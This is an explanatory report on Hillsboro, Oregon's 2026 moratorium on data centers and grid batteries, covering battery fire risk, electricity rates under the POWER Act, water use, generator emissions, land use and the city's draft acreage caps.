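Still, the reliability argument is a good one, because a battery near Hillsboro can supply the area at peak hours, when less power would then have to come in over busy transmission lines. Blackberry Grove LLC calls the West Union substation critical because demand around Hillsboro is growing fast. But the moratorium let existing batteries keep running, so the council risked only the benefits of new ones.

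It is harder to judge what batteries do for affordability. PGE says they reduce expensive short-term purchases of electricity, which makes sense given how they work, but the savings also have to cover the cost of building and maintaining them. PGE canceled a small battery at its Camino del Sol solar farm because the estimated cost exceeded a limit in its agreement with regulators. (Whether data centers raise other customers' bills is a separate question.)

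### Why the council included them anyway

Council members Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris accepted that batteries and data centers are different but said the two often come together. Bartholomew reported that they still wanted time to study both.

This was only a partial answer to Capage, since the city could have studied batteries without refusing applications for them. The council's better argument was that its code had no category for batteries. The city told residents in an August survey that the code "does not specifically address" battery storage. Staff would have had to fit an application into an existing category, much as they had treated data centers as industrial services.

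Marion County, south of Portland, had found the same gap a year earlier. When its planning director asked the county's governing board whether the zoning laws allowed utility-scale batteries, the board restricted them, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Local authorities enact moratoriums on large-scale BESS development in Oregon, New York* (2025).

The council may also have worried that battery developers would hurry to apply before new rules took effect, as data center companies had done before the state's pause on tax breaks. But there is no public evidence of a similar rush for batteries in Hillsboro, so this reason is weaker for batteries than for data centers.

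Capage was partly right about the work plan, since the August survey suggests that staff had made more progress on data centers than on battery storage. The survey asked about specific acreage limits for data centers in two industrial zones, but its battery question gave a definition and asked whether residents agreed with unspecified "limitations for the use".

### How dangerous are the batteries?

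The main safety concern about batteries is fire, because a faulty lithium-ion cell can overheat and ignite the cells around it. In January 2025, a fire at a battery plant in Moss Landing, California, forced more than 1,200 people from their homes, according to *Battery Storage Boom Faces Growing Resistance* (Sisson, 2026). Another fire broke out there in September 2026, when some of the batteries still held a charge.

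Sisson also cites the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization that utilities help fund, for a 98% fall in the number of fire incidents since 2018. The figure almost certainly refers to the rate of fires per unit of storage. For the number itself to have fallen 98% and still be at least one a year, there must have been at least 50 fires in 2018, when the world had only a few gigawatts of batteries. The world now has more than 600 gigawatts, so a 98% lower rate could still mean as many fires each year as before, or more.

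For a city deciding whether to allow one battery, the rate is the more useful figure, and it has improved greatly. EPRI says no battery incident has caused a reported injury or death since 2019, when an explosion in Surprise, Arizona, hurt first responders. That presumably refers to the United States, since a battery explosion in Beijing killed two firefighters in 2021. An EPRI researcher told Sisson that incidents now cause property damage and lost revenue, not "other public impacts", but the fire at Moss Landing forced people to evacuate.

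Newer designs are meant to keep a fire small. The batteries that burned at Moss Landing in January 2025 were inside a former power plant building, where fire could spread through a huge number of them. Blackberry Grove LLC plans to use separate steel cabinets, each about 20 feet long with its own cooling and fire detection. A monitoring system would cut power to cells that behaved abnormally. The company says the cabinets will meet international safety standards and a fire in one will not spread to the next. It also plans to follow the National Fire Protection Association's fire detection standards. Many American fire departments use the association's codes.

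The developer is describing equipment that it has not yet chosen. Its comparison of the fumes to those from burning wood, paper or plastic is also too reassuring, because burning lithium-ion batteries can release toxic gases such as hydrogen fluoride. Safety equipment can also malfunction after it is installed. During Coffee Creek's first months, wiring and installation problems repeatedly set off false gas alarms, so PGE added checks to its procedures.

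At Blackberry Grove, the equipment would be at least 150 feet from neighboring properties and more than 200 feet from any home. That distance would help keep flames from reaching a house, but smoke can travel much farther, and Liberty High School is a little over half a mile away. A city can't easily solve this by moving batteries to remote land, because they are most useful near the people and businesses that use the power. The fire evidence is a good reason for Hillsboro to set rules for spacing, equipment and emergency access, but a weak reason to keep modern batteries out altogether.

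### Did the city later treat batteries differently?

Hillsboro kept batteries and data centers under the same moratorium but began writing different rules for them. The August proposal defined batteries separately and did not apply the data center acreage limits to them. The zoning rules the council approved in October and the proposed extension of the moratorium both covered batteries and data centers, according to The Portland Focal.

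No developer or utility appears to have publicly blamed the moratorium for delaying a particular battery. Constable was already running, and the battery for Aligned could continue if the companies had applied before July 27. Otherwise it would probably have had to wait, because at 31 megawatts it exceeds the 20-megawatt limit in the city's primary use test. Nottingham still had a permit hearing scheduled for November 19, according to BrightNight's *Investing in the community for a more resilient grid*, but that was in Sherwood and was unrelated to Hillsboro's moratorium.

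The pause may have discouraged companies that had not yet announced a project. Sisson reports that the battery industry does not see short moratoriums as a big threat but worries about ones that last several years. With a six-month extension, Hillsboro's moratorium would last about 10 months, slightly longer than PGE took to build and test Coffee Creek.

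## What is known about the effects of data centers on power, water, land and air in Hillsboro?

Hillsboro's data centers use little of the city's water and seem to have added only a small amount to household electricity bills so far, although regulators have not decided who should pay for some grid upgrades. The data centers' diesel generators rarely run, but nobody appears to have estimated how much they would pollute the city in a long blackout. The effect on land is the easiest to see, because data centers take up space that factories or farms could have used. The city planned its own reports on environmental and economic effects but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

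### How a data center can raise or lower other people's bills

Courthouse News reported that Tammy Carpenter, a 2026 state legislative candidate, met many voters who worried about data centers after their electricity bills went up. Tualatin Riverkeepers says households are already paying for the industry's growth. The group puts PGE's spending on transmission upgrades for data centers in Washington County at around $210 million and says the utility has raised rates by more than 50% in five years.

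PGE argues that growth helps other customers. According to *Data Center Advisory Committee* (McFarland, 2026), a set of slides by the utility's chief customer officer, large users spread the fixed costs of the grid "across a far wider base".

Either can happen. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on a grid that delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, or $10 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 780 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $94 a year toward the grid. Now suppose a developer plans a data center that would use another 1 million megawatt-hours a year.

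| What happens | Grid costs that customers share | Cost per megawatt-hour | Change in the household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing grid can serve the data center | $100 million | $9.09 | $8.51 lower |
| The utility needs new lines costing $20 million a year, and all customers share the cost | $120 million | $10.91 | $8.51 higher |
| The data center pays for the new lines and its share of the old grid | $100 million | $9.09 | $8.51 lower |
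| The utility builds the lines, but the data center never opens | $120 million | $12.00 | $18.72 higher |

If all customers share the cost of the new lines, the household saves money only if the lines cost less than $10 million a year. Other customers also lose money if the utility has to buy electricity for the data center at a higher price than the data center pays.

PGE's own figures suggest that growth has recently cost other customers money. The utility told the Oregon Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates its rates, that growing demand brought in $40.8 million in revenue but left about $12.4 million of the extra power costs uncovered, according to the PUC's *Order No. 26-154* (2026). Divided evenly among PGE's 963,000 customers, the shortfall would be about $13 each.

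PGE can sometimes serve more demand without building much. McFarland says the utility found more than 80 megawatts of spare capacity by studying when data centers could reduce their use. In Hillsboro, PGE is coating power lines with ceramic, which can increase their capacity by up to 20% on the hottest days.

### How much of PGE's demand comes from data centers?

Data centers have probably driven most of the recent growth in industrial demand at Portland General Electric (PGE). That demand rose 10% a year from 2020 to 2025, or about 61% in total, and PGE expects the same rate through 2030. The Alliance of Western Energy Consumers, which represents large energy users, told the Oregon Public Utility Commission that data centers accounted for most of the growth in demand from customers on PGE's industrial rates. The alliance has an interest in distinguishing its members from data centers, but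 no other local industry is known to have grown so quickly.

Quartz (2026) reports that PGE's data center customers used an average of 50 megawatts in early 2020, about as much as 47,000 typical households. In 2025 and early 2026, PGE signed contracts with five large customers for a total of 430 megawatts. That is more than eight times the 2020 average, though customers do not use their full contracted capacity all the time, and some of the five may not be data centers.

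Data centers' current share of PGE's load is harder to determine, but a July 2026 rate change allows a rough estimate. The PUC raised rates for large data centers by 29% and lowered them by 1.3% to 2.1% for everyone else. If PGE's total revenue stayed the same, large data centers had been paying 4% to 7% of it. Their share of the electricity would be larger, perhaps a tenth, because they pay less per kilowatt-hour.

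### What the POWER Act changed

Data centers had been paying PGE about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid closer to 20, according to a watchdog group cited in *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026). Some difference is reasonable because a data center takes a large, steady supply at high voltage and doesn't need the poles and small transformers that bring power to a neighborhood. The dispute was over whether 8 cents covered the full cost of serving data centers.

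In 2025 the Oregon Legislature passed House Bill 3546, the POWER Act, which requires the PUC to create a separate class of customers for data centers that can use 20 megawatts or more. The commission must set rates for this class that reflect the utility's cost of serving it and limit the risk that other customers will pay that cost. The class includes landlords whose tenants run the computers, so it can cover Hillsboro's colocation data centers.

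The PUC's order of May 7, 2026, put the law into effect for PGE. Its main rules address the ways the household in the example could lose money:

- **Growth:** When PGE invests in power supply or transmission because demand is rising, the customer classes behind the increase pay in proportion. PGE wanted this to last three to ten years for each investment. The commission removed the time limit.
- **Local equipment:** A data center pays the full cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve it.
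- **Unused capacity:** A data center pays for at least 90% of the generation and transmission capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. PGE had proposed 80%.
- **Early departure:** A 20-megawatt data center must sign a contract for at least 10 years. The minimum rises by a year for every extra 10 megawatts, up to 30 years, and a company that leaves early pays an exit fee.

The commission chose 90% because other customers get some use out of the capacity that data centers leave idle. PGE's data centers use about 79% of their peak demand on average, but the remaining 21% is not always available when others need it.

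Data centers of 100 megawatts or more also pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, which would come to about $6.9 million a year for a 100-megawatt data center with average use. The money goes toward help such as home repairs and energy efficiency for households that struggle with their bills. The PUC said very large data centers compete for scarce clean power and transmission, which can raise costs across the region in ways that are hard to measure.

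PGE also cannot connect new data centers until enough emissions-free power is available. This requirement protects the state's clean energy targets, but it could delay projects in Hillsboro whatever the council decides about land use.

### How much have data centers added to household bills?

The new rates took effect on July 8, 2026. A typical household saves $1.91 a month, according to Oregon PUC's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. If data centers paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour before the 29% increase, they now pay a little over 10 cents.

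The $1.91 monthly reduction roughly measures how much households had been overpaying under the old rates. It implies a monthly bill of about $147 before the change. If that bill had risen 50% in five years, the increase was about $49, and the new rates reversed 4% of it. Most of the increase probably had other causes. PGE, for instance, spent $1.1 billion on capital projects in 2025 to make the grid more resilient and cut emissions as well as to serve growth.

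The $1.91 figure may be too low, because the PUC has not settled who should pay for the Shute and Evergreen substations, which are part of the Hillsboro Reliability Project. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, says the substations serve no households. PGE says they serve a range of customers, but it did not tell the commission which ones. In 2023, commission staff recommended that large customers pay for the project. In its May order, the PUC said it still lacked the evidence to assign the cost to data centers. It told PGE to study who caused the upgrades and file the results with its next general rate case.

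The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, argued more broadly in its *CUB Opening Brief* that PGE's proposal did not properly charge data centers for their costs. It also said PGE often installs equipment about two years before a data center opens and adds the cost to rates in the meantime. The PUC said this might sometimes violate state law but left the question for a later case.

Households may not notice the July savings for long, because PGE wants to raise residential rates by nearly 4% in 2027, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric proposes to raise residential rates by nearly 4%* (2026). That would add almost $6 a month to a typical bill, three times what the July change saved. It would be the eighth straight annual increase, according to Oregon Capital Chronicle's *Oregonians can comment Nov. 10 on PGE’s proposed rate increase* (2026). The POWER Act can change each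 customer's share of PGE's costs, but it does not stop the total from rising.

### Do data centers use much of Hillsboro's water?

About 14 data center sites in Hillsboro together used 111 million gallons of water in 2025, or roughly 304,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). That was 1.76% of the city's water use. Tualatin Riverkeepers says that a smaller data center can use 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day on its own.

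Data centers in other parts of Oregon use far more water than those in Hillsboro. Google's data centers in The Dalles used about 550 million gallons in 2025, according to *Thirst for Data* (2026), a report on how states are responding to the industry's water use. The Water Policy and Innovation Service (2026) reports about 70 million gallons for a single campus in central Oregon. The table compares these figures with those for Hillsboro from Iverson and Dias (2026), in *Data Centers in the City of Hillsboro*.

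| Water user | Gallons in a year | Share of the city's water use |
|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro data centers, 2025 | 112 million | 1.8% |
| Hillsboro single-family homes, 2025 | 1,645 million | 26.1% |
| Other Hillsboro industry, 2025 | 3,129 million | 49.6% |
| Google in The Dalles, 2025 | About 550 million | Nearly 40% |
| An 11-building campus in central Oregon, 2024 | About 70 million | Not given |

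The Hillsboro figure is an estimate. The City of Hillsboro says its water department doesn't have a separate category for data centers, so it matched its records to a list of addresses. The department also has no figures for the part of the city that gets its water from the Tualatin Valley Water District. Even if the true total were twice as high, data centers would use less than 4% of the city's water.

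### Why cooling matters

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which data centers must remove. Evaporative cooling does this by evaporating water, so it needs a constant supply. A closed-loop system circulates the same water past the equipment and needs only occasional refilling. Some data centers use outside air or air conditioning, and some combine several methods. The City of Hillsboro says most data centers in the city use closed-loop systems.

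The term "closed-loop" can be misleading, because some data centers release the loop's heat by evaporating other water. Measured water use is therefore better evidence of evaporation than the name of the cooling system, and in Hillsboro it suggests that evaporation is limited.

Saving water can mean using more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems across the United States, notes that waterless cooling is less efficient and adds to the strain on the grid during summer peaks. Hillsboro's low water use may therefore be partly due to cooling that uses more power, though no one has measured this trade-off locally.

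Annual totals can hide high demand on hot days, when a city's pumps and treatment plants are already busy, according to the same study. If Hillsboro's data centers had used their entire 111 million gallons in just 60 hot days, they would have needed 1.85 million gallons a day. That is well within the nearly 12 million gallons a day of treatment capacity the city has left over on its busiest day.

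### Water bills and wastewater

Residents have also asked whether data centers are behind the region's new water supply from the Willamette River, a project that Tualatin Riverkeepers says costs $1.6 billion. The city began planning a second supply 30 years ago, and the new water will not reach the industrial area in north Hillsboro until at least the mid-2030s. The city is therefore unlikely to be building the new supply mainly for data centers.

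Hillsboro has proposed raising water rates for all customers in 2027 and 2028 (City of Hillsboro, 2026). Data centers already pay more per gallon than households do. The city says data centers won't raise residential rates because it studies the cost of serving each type of customer every five or six years. That should keep rates roughly fair over time, though a fast-growing industry could underpay between studies. The city is also reviewing how it classifies data centers.

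Tualatin Riverkeepers is concerned about the cooling water that data centers discharge, which it says can make wastewater 5 to 15°F warmer and can contain chemicals that prevent corrosion or kill bacteria. Warm water threatens salmon in the Tualatin River, where the state set a limit on heat pollution in 2001. The city responds that all its wastewater goes to Clean Water Services, the local sewer utility, for treatment.

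Neither side gives measurements from Hillsboro's data centers, but the volume of water suggests that the heating is small. If all 304,000 gallons a day entered the sewer 15°F warmer than other wastewater and mixed with about 17 million gallons, the city's average daily water use, the mixture would be about a quarter of a degree warmer. This calculation doesn't cover the chemicals, which can matter in much smaller amounts.

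### What the backup generators emit

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the power fails. Of the 39 data center campuses in Oregon with air permits, 16 are in Hillsboro and another 16 are in the Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla area, according to *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026), a presentation from the state Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ). The 39 campuses have 2,482 large generators in total. Loyd does not give a total for Hillsboro, but the city could have around a thousand, since most Oregon data centers have 50 to 100 generators, according to *Data Centers in Oregon* (Martin, 2023).

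Operators normally test each generator for 30 minutes every two weeks and run a longer test once a year. The generators need about 12 hours a year for maintenance, according to OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026). Federal rules allow up to 100 hours of non-emergency use, and most Oregon permits are stricter.

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, fine particles and toxic chemicals. Filters and catalysts can remove much of this pollution, but state and federal rules do not require them on emergency generators, because the generators run so little. In 2025 DEQ began offering a faster permit to data centers that install all three main pollution controls. It had not issued any of these permits by the end of July 2026.

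The best local evidence on health is a study of a 49-generator data center that Stack Infrastructure planned on Starr Boulevard. The state requires new facilities to estimate the health risk from their toxic emissions. According to Oregon DEQ's *Cleaner Air Oregon Health Risk Assessment Results* (2021), Stack's generators could cause nine extra cancer cases for every million residents exposed for 70 years, below the state's limit of 10. The estimated risk from short-term exposure was at the limit.

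The result narrowly met the state's standards, but it is a prediction the company made before building, not a measurement of the air. Because the test covers one facility at a time, two neighboring data centers could each pass while a home between them received more pollution than either would be allowed to cause alone.

### What would happen in a blackout?

Air permits for Oregon's data centers mostly cover normal testing. DEQ does not directly regulate emergency use, though each data center must keep its total emissions of major pollutants below 100 tons a year. OPB found that the permits do not list how much a data center could pollute during an outage or account for the combined pollution from several neighboring data centers.

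OPB (2026) estimated that if all 14 large data centers in eastern Oregon's Lower Umatilla Basin lost power for an hour, their generators could emit as much pollution as 38,000 semi-trucks driving for an hour. That estimate doesn't apply to Hillsboro. All of Oregon's operating hyperscale data centers are in the eastern half of the state, according to Wirkkala and colleagues, so Hillsboro's are generally smaller and probably have less generating capacity. But Hillsboro's are in a suburb, where more people would breathe the exhaust.

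State regulators have not modeled the risk from the growth in data centers, according to Sal (2026) in OPB's newsletter *First Look*. Martin, who worked on air quality modeling at DEQ, had already listed reasons for concern in 2023: high hourly emissions of nitrogen oxides, small sites and existing particle pollution. Martin also noted that many data centers were close together.

DEQ inspects data centers, requires emissions tests and reviews operators' reports, but these checks don't measure the air in nearby neighborhoods. Aaron Nichols, whose children attend an elementary school near the data centers, worries about the air there. The infrequent testing suggests the everyday risk is low, but nobody appears to have published air readings from the school to confirm this.

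Grid shortages could also lead to more generator use. Some utilities pay large customers to switch to their own power when electricity is scarce. Most Oregon data centers' permits do not allow this, and federal rules limit it to 50 hours a year. If the state relaxed its permits, data centers could help prevent blackouts, but they would also emit more diesel exhaust on days when the grid was under strain.

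### Noise and light

Data centers' cooling fans make noise day and night, and their generators make noise during tests. Courthouse News described a data center humming across the street from the Shute-Meierjurgen Farmstead. No noise measurements from Hillsboro appear to have been published, so it is hard to say how far the sound carries or whether it exceeds the city's limits.

Generator tests may bother neighbors more than the short running times suggest. If Stack tested its 49 generators one at a time, neighbors could hear a generator for a total of more than 24 hours every two weeks. Testing several at once would take less time but make more noise.

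Jacob Roloff, one of the farmers suing over the tax breaks, can see three data centers from the family farmhouse and complains that development lights up the view all night. Some of the light also comes from a sports stadium and a golf entertainment venue.

### What happens to the land?

Farmers say that data centers are destroying some of the best soil in the world. Roloff told Courthouse News that construction crews strip away the topsoil, which is generally only a few inches deep, with clay not far below. Nichols, who used to farm in upstate New York, considers the land around Hillsboro about two and a half times as productive. Restoring the soil would be much harder than demolishing a data center.

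Not all of Hillsboro's data centers replaced farms. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's slides describe some on undeveloped land and others in converted buildings. Nobody appears to have published how many acres were still farmland shortly before construction. Where crops grew, the city had already set the land aside for industry, so a factory or warehouse might have replaced them anyway.

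Data centers may do more harm to farmland indirectly, by using up industrial sites and creating pressure to expand the city. In March 2026, the City of Hillsboro counted roughly 430 acres of data center sites, more than the 373 acres of rural land that Senate Bill 1586 would have brought inside the urban growth boundary. Less of that expansion might have been needed if the city had kept more of its industrial land for manufacturers, although a large factory may need a single site bigger than any of the data centers' sites.

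Land prices have risen too. Twelve years ago, Nichols bought a 30-acre farm with a modest house for just over $500,000. A nearby 40-acre parcel with no buildings was recently for sale at $8 million, or $200,000 an acre. No farmer could expect to earn that back by growing vegetables, and Nichols says only the data center industry can afford it. But this is one asking price, and the owner may be hoping for any kind of development.

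Tualatin Riverkeepers raises other concerns about construction, including lost wetlands and more runoff from roofs and pavement. It also mentions a chemical from tires that is poisonous to coho salmon. These effects are plausible, but the group does not say how many acres or how much runoff Hillsboro would see. Warehouses would cover the ground in much the same way and probably attract more trucks. The group's stronger point is that agencies review projects individually, and no state or federal agency is responsible for studying their combined effect on the watershed.

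A factory would usually provide many more jobs than a data center on the same site, but it could also use more resources. One former Hillsboro solar panel manufacturer, now out of business, needed about 150 million gallons of water a year, more than the 14 data center sites combined. The case for saving land for factories depends partly on whether manufacturers want that land, and there is no public list of companies that tried to build in Hillsboro but lost a site to a data center.

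## What rules did the city write during the moratorium, and was it extended?

In October 2026 the Hillsboro council unanimously approved zoning rules that set where data centers and battery storage can go and how companies must seek approval, according to The Portland Focal. The city's August draft left room for only 29 more acres of stand-alone data centers, not counting Jackson East, which already had its own limits. The council may have changed that figure before the vote. The council was due to decide on November 17 whether to extend the moratorium by up to six months, but news outlets do not appear to have reported the result by early December.

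### Why the city split the work in two

In Phase I, planned for summer and fall 2026, the council would define data centers and battery storage as land uses and decide which zones could have them. Phase II, planned for winter and spring 2027, would cover facility design, fees, and tax breaks.

The City of Hillsboro says it needs to complete studies and gather local information so that its standards are based on facts and "can withstand legal challenges". This reasoning makes the most sense for the design standards, because a company required to build lower or farther from a school could ask what evidence justified the cost.

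The council settled the location rules before the studies were finished because the old code would have applied again as soon as the moratorium ended. The first limits were therefore based on the council's judgment about how much land data centers should have, not on measured effects.

### From the August draft to the October vote

The city planned to mail notices on August 5 to property owners in the affected zones, who could no longer rush to file under the old rules.

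The City of Hillsboro expected to release the draft rules only 24 hours before the Planning Commission's work session on August 12. At the session, commissioners discussed the proposed definitions and acreage limits, as well as concerns about noise, safety and distance from schools, according to Govly's *Hillsboro Planning Commission Work Session August 12, 2026* (2026), a short online summary of the meeting.

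The city opened a survey on the draft the same day and kept it open until September 6. The commission held its public hearing on August 26, before the survey closed. Govly's *Hillsboro Planning Commission Meeting August 26, 2026* (2026) reports that people testified about environmental effects, loopholes and whether the proposed protections were adequate. Commissioners debated whether the process was moving too fast. They put off further discussion until September 9 so staff could bring more information and possible revisions.

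That was six days before the council's first reading, scheduled for September 15. The second reading was due on October 6, and the council approved the rules sometime that month, so the city seems to have kept roughly to its timetable. The city probably moved quickly in large part because of the moratorium's 120-day limit.

### Where could data centers go under the draft?

Besides the industrial zones, the old code allowed data centers in the Commercial-General zone and in three mixed-use zones called Neighborhood Center, Research Park and Office/Research.

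Hillsboro proposed to prohibit stand-alone data centers in all of these zones except Industrial Park and Industrial Sanctuary, and to cap their total acreage in each of those two.

| Zone | Proposed cap | Acres already committed | Acres left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Park | 215 | 203 | 12 |
| Industrial Sanctuary | 310 | 293 | 17 |
| Both | 525 | 496 | 29 |

The committed land includes existing data centers and projects with a right to go ahead under the old rules. In July the city counted a total of 570 acres of data center sites, so the other 74 acres or so are probably in Jackson East and in zones where the draft would ban new data centers.

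Staff appear to have based the caps on the acreage already committed. Adding 5% to that acreage and rounding up to the next multiple of five gives exactly 215 and 310 acres. Staff may have used another method, but either way the draft came close to freezing the industry's acreage in these zones.

Hillsboro's 23 sites averaged about 25 acres in July, and a site of that size would not fit under either cap. The smallest covers 3.5 acres, and the caps would allow three sites of that size in Industrial Park and four in Industrial Sanctuary.

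Known demand was probably higher than that. In June the city listed five possible sites, totaling 177 acres, where nobody had yet applied for a permit. By late July its count of sites that were built, under construction or in permitting had grown by two sites and 100 acres. If those two came from the list, the other three cover about 77 acres, well over twice what the draft would allow outside Jackson East.

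### What the caps would not limit

An acreage cap doesn't limit how many servers a company can install on its land. In April, city staff told the governor's data center committee that companies were increasingly building multistory data centers, according to slides from the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee. If a company used all 12 acres left in Industrial Park and covered 40% of the land with buildings, it would have about 209,000 square feet of floor space with one story and about 627,000 with three. The three-story buildings could hold three times as many servers and need roughly three times as much power and backup generation, but they would count the same toward the cap.

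The draft did more for people who wanted to save industrial land than for those worried about electricity or diesel exhaust, though a height limit in Phase II could reduce the difference.

It is unclear from the city's survey whether staff counted land that operators own but have not built on at existing campuses as committed. If they did, an operator could add buildings there without using any of the remaining 29 acres. If they counted only approved buildings and their surroundings, later phases of a large campus would compete with new projects for those 29 acres.

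The survey also did not cover who would get the last acres. If the city accepts applications in the order they arrive, companies will have a strong incentive to file as soon as the moratorium ends.

### One site under the old and new rules

Suppose a company owns 25 vacant acres in the Industrial Sanctuary zone and wants to use them all for a data center. In June 2026, the company could have applied for a Type II review, and staff would have approved the project if it met the code.

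Under the August draft, the project would bring the zone's total to 318 acres, 8 over the cap. The company could use at most 17 acres for the data center, if nobody else had claimed them, and would have to find another use for the rest. Selling the whole site to a manufacturer might be better for the company and is roughly what the city wants.

The answer would be different in other zones or for other kinds of project:

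| Proposal | Old code | August draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10-acre data center in Industrial Park | Allowed | Allowed, leaving 2 acres under the cap |
| 25-acre data center in Industrial Sanctuary | Allowed | 8 acres too large |
| 5-acre data center in Research Park | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Server building for a factory on the same lot | Allowed | Allowed, with possible limits on type and size |
| Grid battery | No specific rules | Defined, with limits still to be specified |

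During the moratorium, the city won't accept applications for any of these except a server building small enough to pass the primary use test.

### Accessory data centers and batteries

The draft allowed a data center as an "accessory use", which the city defined as a use incidental and subordinate to a property's main use and on the same lot. The city's example was a manufacturer with offices, fabrication space and a smaller data center. This would protect employers that need their own computers.

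Allowing accessory data centers could also create a loophole, depending on the limits. Without a power limit like the one in the moratorium, staff could reasonably treat a small server room as subordinate to a factory even if it used 30% of the site's electricity. A developer might also build a warehouse with a data center beside it and rent space in the data center to outside companies. The city said its limits might cover the type of data center as well as its size, so it could prevent such rentals by requiring an accessory data center to serve only the business on the site.

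The battery definition had the opposite problem because it was very broad. It covered "one or more devices" that store and discharge electricity, mainly to supply a building or the grid, along with their enclosures, cooling and control systems. Read literally, that includes a home battery in a garage, and it could also include the batteries that keep a hospital's computers running until its generators start. A minimum size or a list of exemptions would fix this. The city said it would add limitations, but its survey gave no details.

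### What changed before the final vote?

The clearest requests for changes were for buffers around schools and for public hearings on new projects. Council member Kipperlyn Sinclair had already called for such hearings.

The council may have acted on that request. The Portland Focal describes the October rules as covering how facilities must seek approval, a subject that the August survey did not raise. But that wording could also refer to the staff review, if the council kept it, or to the separate requirement to confirm utility service.

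The school buffers probably had to wait, because the city's plan lists them among the possible Phase II standards and commissioners had only a few days to recommend anything new before the council's first reading. The Focal doesn't report the final acreage caps or the limits on accessory data centers and batteries, so the August figures show what the city intended but may not match what it now enforces.

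### Confirming utility service before applying

The city also planned to require data center developers to confirm that utility service is available before they submit a land use application. It listed this requirement separately from the code amendments and used the word "implement", not "adopt", so staff may have been able to introduce it without a council vote. The city has not publicly explained what proof it will accept or which utilities it means. Electricity must be the main one, since some Hillsboro data centers have struggled to get enough power to run at full size.

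The timing matters because filing an application locks in the current rules. Without the new requirement, a company could lock in those rules for a site that had no prospect of power, and could perhaps also reserve some of the last acres under the cap. The requirement prevents both until a utility confirms that it can serve the site.

The effect depends on what kind of proof the city requires. A letter from PGE saying it expects to have capacity would be easy to get and might mean little. A signed contract would be much stronger proof, but PGE's contracts for large data centers now run for at least 10 years, and few companies would sign one before knowing whether they could build. The city will probably ask for something closer to a letter.

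Even a letter could be hard to get, though, because state regulators have barred PGE from connecting new data centers until enough emissions-free power is available. The requirement would so give PGE considerable influence over which projects reach the city. It would have little immediate effect, since the city accepts hardly any data center applications during the moratorium.

### What is left for Phase II

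By mid-November the city had begun work on building standards and environmental requirements. It also plans to revise the community service fee and its enterprise zone policy, implement any state recommendations and changes, and explore a program to help people with utility bills.

The community service fee may be less useful than residents hope. House Bill 4084 limits future data center exemptions to three years, so the higher rate for years four and five won't apply to them. At the current 33% rate, a company that avoids $1.7 million in tax a year would pay $1.68 million in fees over three years. If the council raised the rate to 50%, it would pay $2.55 million, or about $870,000 more.

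The city would not collect any of that until the state allows new data center exemptions again, in fall 2027 at the earliest. A higher fee probably wouldn't apply to the 17 exemptions from spring 2026, because those companies have already signed agreements.

The council also can't set enterprise zone policy alone. It coordinates with other local taxing districts, and the state has to approve the result, according to the City of Hillsboro. The council will soon have to decide whether to renew the zone, which the city says expires on June 30, 2028, a year later than the date in the lawsuit over the tax breaks. The decision could give the council more influence than the fee, because the council could let the zone expire, but that would also end the tax break for manufacturers.

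### The studies and what the work has cost

The city promised to start its environmental and economic analysis during Phase I, and The Portland Focal reported in mid-November that the studies were under way. Officials planned to share the results with residents and ask for comments before finalizing the Phase II rules, but had not announced how or when.

The city says the research will focus on conditions in Hillsboro. This is sensible, but measuring noise or air quality near data centers takes longer than collecting studies from other cities, and the initial 120 days were unlikely to be enough.

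No total cost for the studies, consultants or staff time appears to be public. The city has acknowledged that other work, including scheduled changes to its housing code, may be delayed because it reassigned staff to the new rules. It did not say which housing changes would wait or for how long. With a six-month extension, the slowdown in other work could last about 10 months instead of four.

Some other planning continued. Govly reports that at the August 12 work session, commissioners also heard about a development strategy that includes housing and measures to limit displacement, which the city hoped to adopt later in the year. Still, slower work on housing rules is a drawback in a city where residents complain about the cost of living, and it deserves more attention than it has received.

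### Did the council extend the moratorium?

The council probably extended the moratorium, but neither the available news coverage nor the city's project page confirms it. As of December 2, the page still said the council "could extend" the moratorium for six months. The city may not have updated the page, so this wording is weak evidence that the council let the moratorium expire.

There are several reasons to expect an extension. The city raised the possibility in July and scheduled half of its work for after the first 120 days. The council voted unanimously in both July and October. On October 22, OPB reported in *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) that Hillsboro officials "have embraced the push to slow and regulate these developments".

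The main argument for an extension is that the October rules were incomplete. If the moratorium ended on November 24, companies could apply the next day and would never have to meet the Phase II standards. A data center near a school could go ahead without a buffer, for example, even if the council required one a few months later.

However, letting the moratorium expire was less risky for the council in November than in July. If it kept the August caps, companies could apply to build new stand-alone data centers on only a few dozen acres at most, plus whatever Jackson East's limits allow. State law requires the city to find that the problem behind the moratorium still exists before extending it, and an opponent could argue that the October rules had solved most of it. The city could answer that design standards matter more when the last few sites are close to homes or schools, and that it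 still had little information about batteries.

A full six-month extension would end around May 24, 2027, which might not give the city enough time to adopt the Phase II standards. Phase I took about two months from the mailed notices to the scheduled final reading. At that pace, the city would have to finish the studies, consult residents, and then send out the Phase II notices by about March 23 to adopt the standards in time.

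## How does Hillsboro's moratorium compare with action by the state and other cities?

Hood River, another Oregon city, approved a data center moratorium three months before Hillsboro did, although it had no applications to turn away and little land that would suit a data center. Governor Tina Kotek went further than any city in October 2026, when she told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing certain air and water permits to data centers until July 2027. The pause can stop Hillsboro projects that the city's moratorium allows. Two local governments in eastern Oregon have asked a court to end the pause.

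### Was Hillsboro first?

The council of Hood River, a small city about 60 miles east of Portland, unanimously approved a moratorium on April 27, 2026, to last until the end of the year, Columbia Gorge News reported. Bartholomew was therefore wrong to report in July that no other Oregon city had enacted one.

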